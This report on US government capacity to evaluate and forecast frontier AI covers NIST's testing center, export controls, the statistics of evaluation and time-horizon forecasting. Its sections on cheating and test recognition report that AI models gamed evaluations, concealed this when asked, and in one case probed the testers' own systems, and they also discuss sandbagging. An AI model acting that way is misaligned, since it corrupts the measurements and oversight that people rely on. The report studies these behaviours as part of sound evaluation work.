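# Government capacity to evaluate and forecast frontier AI in the United States, and proposals to fund it through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security

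## What is government capacity to evaluate and forecast AI, and who in the US government has it?

Government capacity to evaluate and forecast frontier AI is a government's ability to determine what the most capable AI models can do, and to estimate what later models will do, without taking the developers' word for either. It requires skilled staff, computing power, access to the models, and a way to get findings to the officials who need them. In the United States, the main holder of this capacity is a small testing unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The unit has had three official names since 2023, so this report calls it the Center. Proposals to expand the government's capacity concern the Center and a second Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces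 export controls.

The argument for such capacity is that developers know more about their models than the government does. A developer works with a model before anyone outside sees it and knows how it scored on internal tests. An official who must decide whether to license an export or warn a bank mostly sees what the developer chooses to publish. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier models secret, and that what does become public circulates among specialists rather than across agencies. Briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to be general, but officials face specific questions, such as how far American laboratories lead Chinese ones or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor that makes it unsafe to use in a power grid.

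### The surprise over Claude Mythos Preview

The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a limited group of technology companies, financial firms and others. *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company's testers had used the model to find critical software flaws of a kind that normally takes the world's best hackers to find, and that the company feared criminals would do the same. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury that same day to warn them about the model. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a less urgent account, saying the bankers were already in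 town and Bessent brought them over, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

Federal agencies waited longer for access to Mythos. On 14 April the government's chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections so that they could begin to use it, but he did not promise access or say when it might come. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that eight weeks later the agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, got full access only in about the second week of June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*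 (DiMolfetta, 2026). *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) described CISA as reportedly scanning government code with the model by early July.

IFP judged that the government was "largely unprepared" during these weeks, despite more than a year of warnings that models were nearing this threshold. The White House formed an interagency task force only after Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had appeared. IFP was arguing for a larger budget for the Center, and its account omits some evidence against its judgment. According to a company official, Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive uses before the limited release. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also noted that Anthropic had disclosed continuing talks with the government when it announced the model. Part of the delay probably also had a political cause, which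 more testing staff would not have fixed. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat earlier in the year, in a dispute over AI safeguards, and the two sides were in court.

A narrower version of IFP's point still holds. The company that had built the model gave the briefing, and an official who wanted a second opinion needed someone in government who could give one. By 5 May the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not list the models there, so it is unclear whether the Center had tested Mythos before April. Either way, officials responsible for national defence were deeply unsure how to assess cyber risk once Mythos existed, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

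### Measuring the present and predicting the future

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models a government has to watch therefore keep changing, and a test that could distinguish between the best systems a year ago may be useless for evaluating today's.

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, as distinct from how it usually behaves. For example, an evaluator might give a model software with a known flaw and record whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. A model that refuses to hack anything may still be able to, and someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals could use that ability. Developers therefore often give the Center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

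Scores also depend on how well the tester handles *elicitation*, which means finding the prompts, tools and computing budget with which a model performs best. IFP points out that results increasingly depend on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run programs or work in many steps, so evaluators have to experiment with different set-ups. They also have to read long transcripts to see whether the model solved the problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A success under controlled conditions is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the tester did not try hard enough.

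A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test conducted before the developer releases the model to the public. It gives officials a chance to prepare and the developer a chance to fix problems. Because only the developer has the model at that point, the government needs the developer's consent to test it, unless a law requires the developer to provide access.

A *capability forecast* is a dated, probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do, which someone can later score. For example, "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 some model will break into this test network without human help" can be scored on 1 January 2028, whereas "AI will soon be dangerous" is too vague to score. An evaluation tests an existing model, so a second team with the same access can repeat it. Forecasters have to reason about models that nobody has built, using trends, the computing power and money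 going into the field, or expert judgement. One outcome is weak evidence of how good their method is, because even a sound 70% forecast should fail three times in ten.

Evaluation and forecasting depend on each other. Forecasters need a series of comparable measurements to identify a trend, and their forecasts help evaluators decide which test to build next. The government could have learned from an evaluation of Mythos in March what the model did to real software. A forecast in 2025 could have given CISA reason to settle in advance how it would get access to such a model. If IFP is right about the year of warnings, there were already enough predictions, and the government also needed someone responsible for turning them into plans.

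### The 2021 proposal

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, made an early and detailed case for government monitoring of AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had no comparable data on AI. Officials instead called in experts when a problem came up, which was slow and haphazard.

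Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already in use and the capabilities still to come. Their model for measuring systems in use was NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They proposed to conduct such audits continuously instead of once, moving from *measurement*, which reduces uncertainty about something, to *monitoring*, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

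To anticipate new capabilities, they proposed tracking published papers, scores on benchmarks (standard test sets that many researchers use), and the inputs to AI progress, which are computing power, data, talent and funding. Inputs might give the earliest warning, because research on scaling laws had found that the performance of language models improves predictably with the computing power used to train them. A government that knew where the largest computing runs were taking place would therefore have some idea of who was about to build something powerful. One of their examples, which takes on a rather different meaning after Mythos, was that a government could act to restore the balance if monitoring showed that AI for attacking computer systems was developing much faster than AI for defending them.

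They wanted government staff to do the core of this work, partly because the staff would learn skills that other departments could use, and partly to reduce dependence on third parties. Contractors could do some of it if officials set the objectives and kept the data. They warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the people making decisions. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each for a named policy customer.

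The 2021 proposal called for much less access to models than the Center now has. Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing what any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal property. They mentioned only in passing that firms might share confidential information about security threats. A government following the plan could not have tested Mythos in April 2026, because ordinary customers could not buy it. At best, the government could have suspected from figures on computing power that such a model was near.

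*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, goes further than Whittlestone and Clark. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to inform AI policy of every sort, from research grants to rules on bias, whereas *The Closing Window* is about knowing when to stop a development before it becomes catastrophic. Relying on measurements for that decision is difficult because, as the paper concedes, benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter and the study of how AI might cause harm is still young.

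Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored their plan, the information gap would widen until some deployment unpleasantly surprised policymakers and led to hurried, ill-informed lawmaking. A deployment did later surprise policymakers, but this is not a clear test of the prediction because the United States had by then adopted part of the plan.

### NIST, BIS and the Center

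NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the agency's main legal powers. NIST may carry out research, publish reference data, sign cooperative research agreements with companies and invite manufacturers to help write voluntary standards. None of these powers lets it demand a model from a developer or delay a release. Because NIST is not a regulator, companies have less reason to be wary of giving its scientists access.

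BIS regulates through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS can refuse the licence and penalise those who ship without one. In AI the controls have mostly concerned chips. For example, the Department of Commerce authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2026 the department also applied export controls to models, and at the start of July it was about to lift them from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). Such decisions depend on what the model can do, so someone has to measure its capabilities first.

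NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both in the Commerce Department for reasons that long predate AI. NIST, the national standards laboratory, has belonged to the department or its predecessor since 1903 because uniform measures serve trade. The Bureau restricts trade by licensing exports, usually for national security. As a result, the scientists who test AI models and the officials who license exports answer to the same Secretary.

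The Center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce (2023) announced on 1 November 2023 as part of NIST. The institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). National security became the Center's main focus, although the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticizes censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Center was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign adversaries' models,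 including any hidden backdoors, and coordinate with BIS. Its tasks no longer included authenticating AI-generated content. It remained part of NIST, and its agreements with developers remained voluntary. The Center leads only the unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, and works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, which have their own expertise and classified information.

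The unit's third name came from an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the executive branch's communications. By 12 October the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The order gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that outdoes people in every domain. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the June 2025 list with "SI" in place of "AI" and two references to a particular NIST laboratory removed.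 The order does not apply to statutes, and the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* exempts historical documents, so readers will see both terms.

The United States has a small capacity to evaluate frontier models. The Center had no permanent director in November 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. IFP judges that the broader function, a team that follows AI progress and foreign competition and tells policymakers in time what to expect, "largely doesn't exist".

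### Four budget terms

Each year the President sends Congress a budget request, which proposes a sum for every agency but provides no money. An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets how much may be spent on it. An appropriation is a law that provides the money for a given fiscal year, which runs from October to September. If Congress has not agreed on appropriations when a fiscal year begins, it can pass a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies, usually at about the previous year's level, and leaves little room for anything new.

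The President requested $27 million for the Center for fiscal year 2027, by IFP's count, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million the year before.

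## How does a government evaluate a frontier model, and what can the result show?

Government testers evaluate a frontier model by obtaining access to it, stating the threat that concerns them, choosing or building tasks, eliciting the model's best performance, repeating the trials, reading the transcripts, and reporting the result with its uncertainty. Later steps usually do not correct a mistake made in an early one. For example, repeating the trials will not reveal that the testers have the wrong version of the model.

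### Access and the threat

Testers can use a released model through its public interface, but the safeguards will block some of the tasks. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model), testers can run it themselves and work around refusals. They must then configure it, and a wrong setting can lower the score without anyone noticing. For a closed model, they need the developer to supply a version with reduced safeguards, as developers often do for the Center. The Center's agreements also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST, which matters when the tasks are secret.

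Unequal access can distort a comparison between models. In July 2026 the Center and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its closest foreign counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on the comparison. But because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

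A single model name can refer to more than one version. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different points in its development. Some people argued in the spring that Mythos was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of that disagreement to results for the earlier, weaker checkpoint.

Stating the threat means deciding who would use the model, against what, and with how much help. In UK AISI's first simulated networks, for example, the attacker already has a foothold in a small company network that nobody is defending, so a success there is weak evidence that the model could attack a bank with a security team. The threat also determines how much computing power the testers should allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out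 that performance at high compute budgets is informative about well-funded attackers, and performance at low budgets about people with few resources. A test in which the model works alone does not measure how much it would help a novice.

### Tasks and elicitation

The simplest tasks are exam questions with fixed answers. In cybersecurity, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain many such steps. Ranges are more like real attacks, but they take experts a long time to build, and UK AISI had only two in the spring of 2026.

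Testers also have to decide whether to use public tasks. A model may have seen a public task and its solution in training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Private tasks avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. Whichever they choose, testers need a way to score the answers, usually with a program, and some idea of how hard the tasks are for people. A procurement notice reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* shows NIST looking for contractors to supply tasks for AI research and software engineering, along with the time human experts take to complete them. Such timings are scarce. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, as it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

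Testers then have to get the model to do its best on these tasks. Many published evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI studied how much this cut-off lowers measured ability. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits ten to a thousand times the usual size. When a transcript grew too long for the model, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they also let the models submit answers repeatedly.

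The gains from a larger token budget varied greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On a software benchmark and a medical one, the extra budget added only about 0.3 points, so a government cannot correct a low-budget score with a rule of thumb. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets on most of the benchmarks, so a small fixed budget can understate how much they have improved.

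Some of these gains depend on help that a real user might not have. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct. Repeated submissions then added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 points without the feedback. A hacker gets this kind of feedback because a break-in either works or fails. But someone designing a pathogen would have to wait for a laboratory result, so a score that relies on immediate feedback would probably overstate the help a model could give them.

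### How far behind was DeepSeek V4 Pro?

In April 2026 the Center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, mainly to estimate how far it lagged behind the best American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes nine benchmarks in five domains. The Center committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests to favor a particular result. It ran the model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to rule out a faulty set-up.

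| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
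| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the Center's version each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

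1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The Center found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit its results, giving equal weight to each of the five domains. It then reported ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's predicted success rate is about 93%. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart, which is roughly the combined uncertainty in their scores, so the evaluation does not clearly separate them.

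On this scale DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The six-month gap between these estimates seems to come mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model was roughly on par with the American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. It did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench, which the Center had built and kept private. The Center's estimate is more credible because the Center chose its tests in advance, although outsiders cannot inspect PortBench.

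The eight-month figure also averages very different results. DeepSeek V4 matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 in science and beat it on all three mathematics tests, but it solved less than half as many hacking tasks as GPT-5.5. All four models scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests were *saturated*, meaning too easy to separate the models. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the hacking results matter far more than the average.

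UK AISI's separate hacking tests of the same model found a lag of five months on narrow tasks. On a simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. UK AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its tests probably understated the open models' abilities slightly, because the testers had not tuned the set-up for those models. The Center's hacking figures have a similar weakness. The Center capped each attempt at 1 million tokens, by a weighted count, whereas McFadyen and colleagues found that hacking scores were still rising at 50 million for all ten models they tested. A higher limit would probably have raised every model's score, and perhaps GPT-5.5's the most.

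### Three successes in ten attempts

UK AISI tested how dangerous Mythos Preview was, mainly with a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model got up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

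UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. These counts alone don't establish whether the model had become twice as good at the task.

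A model does not behave in the same way on every attempt, so the share of successes in a few runs is only a rough guide to its true success rate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs. If p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, its two ends are

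[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 this gives (0.49 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it gives about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap widely, and both results would be unsurprising if the true rate were, say, 45%. Overlap alone does not settle whether the newer checkpoint is better, but a direct comparison also fails to establish that it is. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes in twenty runs between them, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time.

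There is other evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable. It finished UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had not finished it at all. Ten runs can also be enough when the gap is large. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best model in the joint assessment finished it in 7 of 10. If the two models were equally able, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

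Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs. The table shows the intervals testers would get if the two checkpoints kept succeeding in 30% and 60% of their attempts.

| Runs of each checkpoint | Interval at 30% success | Interval at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 39% to 78% |
| 40 | 18% to 45% | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 50% to 69% |

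Testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 390 runs of each. The smaller test is affordable, since UK AISI puts the price of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Stopping at ten runs seems a mistake when the results will inform decisions about a dangerous model, unless the developer's release date leaves no time for more.

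More runs on The Last Ones would not show how a model performs on company networks in general, because the interval covers only the variation between attempts on this one network. A general claim requires tests on many different networks. NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results, which would at least make clear whether an interval supports a claim about one network or about networks in general.

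### Undefended and saturated ranges

The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already gained access to. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in ranges without defenders, and 0% to 55% of the time when other AI agents defended the networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests of hacking ability include active defenders.

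The range was also becoming too easy. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing it on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Once the best models finish a range almost every time, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous or how fast they are improving.

UK AISI therefore built harder ranges. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the models had to devise new techniques, build their own tools and run experiments, which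 UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

This is much stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones, but it has limits. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, and the testers had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. They had also misconfigured a router, which let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step they had meant to require. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Showing that would take another test in which people or AI agents try to stop the attack.

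### Models that cheat

A score can also be wrong because the model never did the task. The Center used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for such cases, and its staff checked the instances of successful cheating that the tool found. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it. The definition applies whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. The Center's *Background* to the post explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the task.

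Some models looked up the answers. GPT-5, for example, found online walkthroughs of hacking challenges and copied the flags from them. Other models satisfied the scoring program without solving the problem. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw to make a server hang, but it instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. According to the Center's full write-up, the testers had also mistakenly left the solution to one challenge in a file that the models could open.

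Successful cheating was rare on most of the Center's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and in 4.8% on the Center's private version of CVE-Bench, where several models found the same loopholes. These are minimum figures because the tool may have missed cases, and they cover only models released in 2025 or earlier.

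UK AISI later found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some hacking tests. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one test, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems. This triggered a security alert, but the score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

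Testers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the model about it. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time when testers asked about them. Often the models had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning either. UK AISI has staff read transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge none of those results comes from successful cheating. Its staff could still have missed a clever case, and testers may not have time to read transcripts this way before a release.

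The most striking example of how much cheating can matter comes from METR, a research non-profit that estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

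| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide.

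METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A government that commissions independent tests to avoid relying on the developer's word could also end up relying partly on the developer's data. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

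### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour. UK AISI mentions growing evaluation awareness as a difficulty in its work on whether models would sabotage research. In the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

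A model might also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be harder to catch than cheating because a deliberate failure can look just like a real one. Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as solving hard tasks but failing easier ones of the same kind. They can also read the model's reasoning if the developer shares it. METR had the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

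### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Once testers have ruled out cheating and broken tasks, a single success shows that a model has an ability in that setting. A failure shows inability only on the assumption that no better prompt, tool or budget would have helped. That assumption was wrong for one of UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but did not do so on the sixth task. When the testers removed the limit, it solved that task on every attempt too.

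Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends up to 28%. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers who stopped there would report that it could not do the task. An attacker who could make fifty independent attempts with the same model, without anyone noticing the failures, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

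Where a model fails also matters. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Testers can make a failure more informative by increasing the computing budget step by step and plotting the results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced The Last Ones, found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no plateau, so the models' failures there partly reflected the budget at which the testers had stopped. McFadyen and colleagues later found that Sonnet 4.5's performance on the same range did level off, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability. A curve that stays flat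 at a low level is much better evidence of inability than a single low score, although it can also flatten because the testing software has problems, such as handling long transcripts badly. Testers should therefore report a failure together with the version, tools, budget and number of attempts, so that officials do not assume it shows a limit of the model.

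## How can a government forecast AI capabilities?

A government can forecast AI capabilities by extrapolating past test results, tracking the computing power and money that go into new models, surveying experts, posting questions on a forecasting platform, or writing scenarios. These methods tend to fail in different ways, so a forecasting unit would benefit from using several and tracking the accuracy of each. Extrapolation is closest to the work of evaluators, and any errors in their measurements carry over into the forecast.

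### Extrapolating a trend

The best-known trend in AI concerns time horizons, the measure that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling continues, the horizon after a time t will be

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D),

where H0 is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. It also reported three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. The table applies each of them to Opus 4.5 for one year.

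| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Range from the interval for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |

The same data support all three forecasts because the doubling time depends on which years are included. It is calculated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, and that slope is steeper for recent models than for early ones. A line that starts in 2019 includes the slower years, while one that starts in 2024 excludes them but is based on few models. The difference compounds, so after two years the fastest trend gives a horizon of about 1,600 hours and the slowest about 70.

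Choosing between the lines requires a view on why growth sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers were expanding this training from a small base, and the post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. Someone who accepts the same data but thinks AI tools are now speeding up AI research would expect the doubling time to shrink further.

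The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that inflates every horizon by the same proportion does not change the doubling time.

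METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks exponential in its early part. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in the early data would therefore produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. A government therefore cannot use extrapolation to predict when growth will slow or whether it will suddenly accelerate.

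*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes forecasts from January 2026 that looked too low within weeks. The long-run trend at the time implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but by March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours.

### The 16-hour limit

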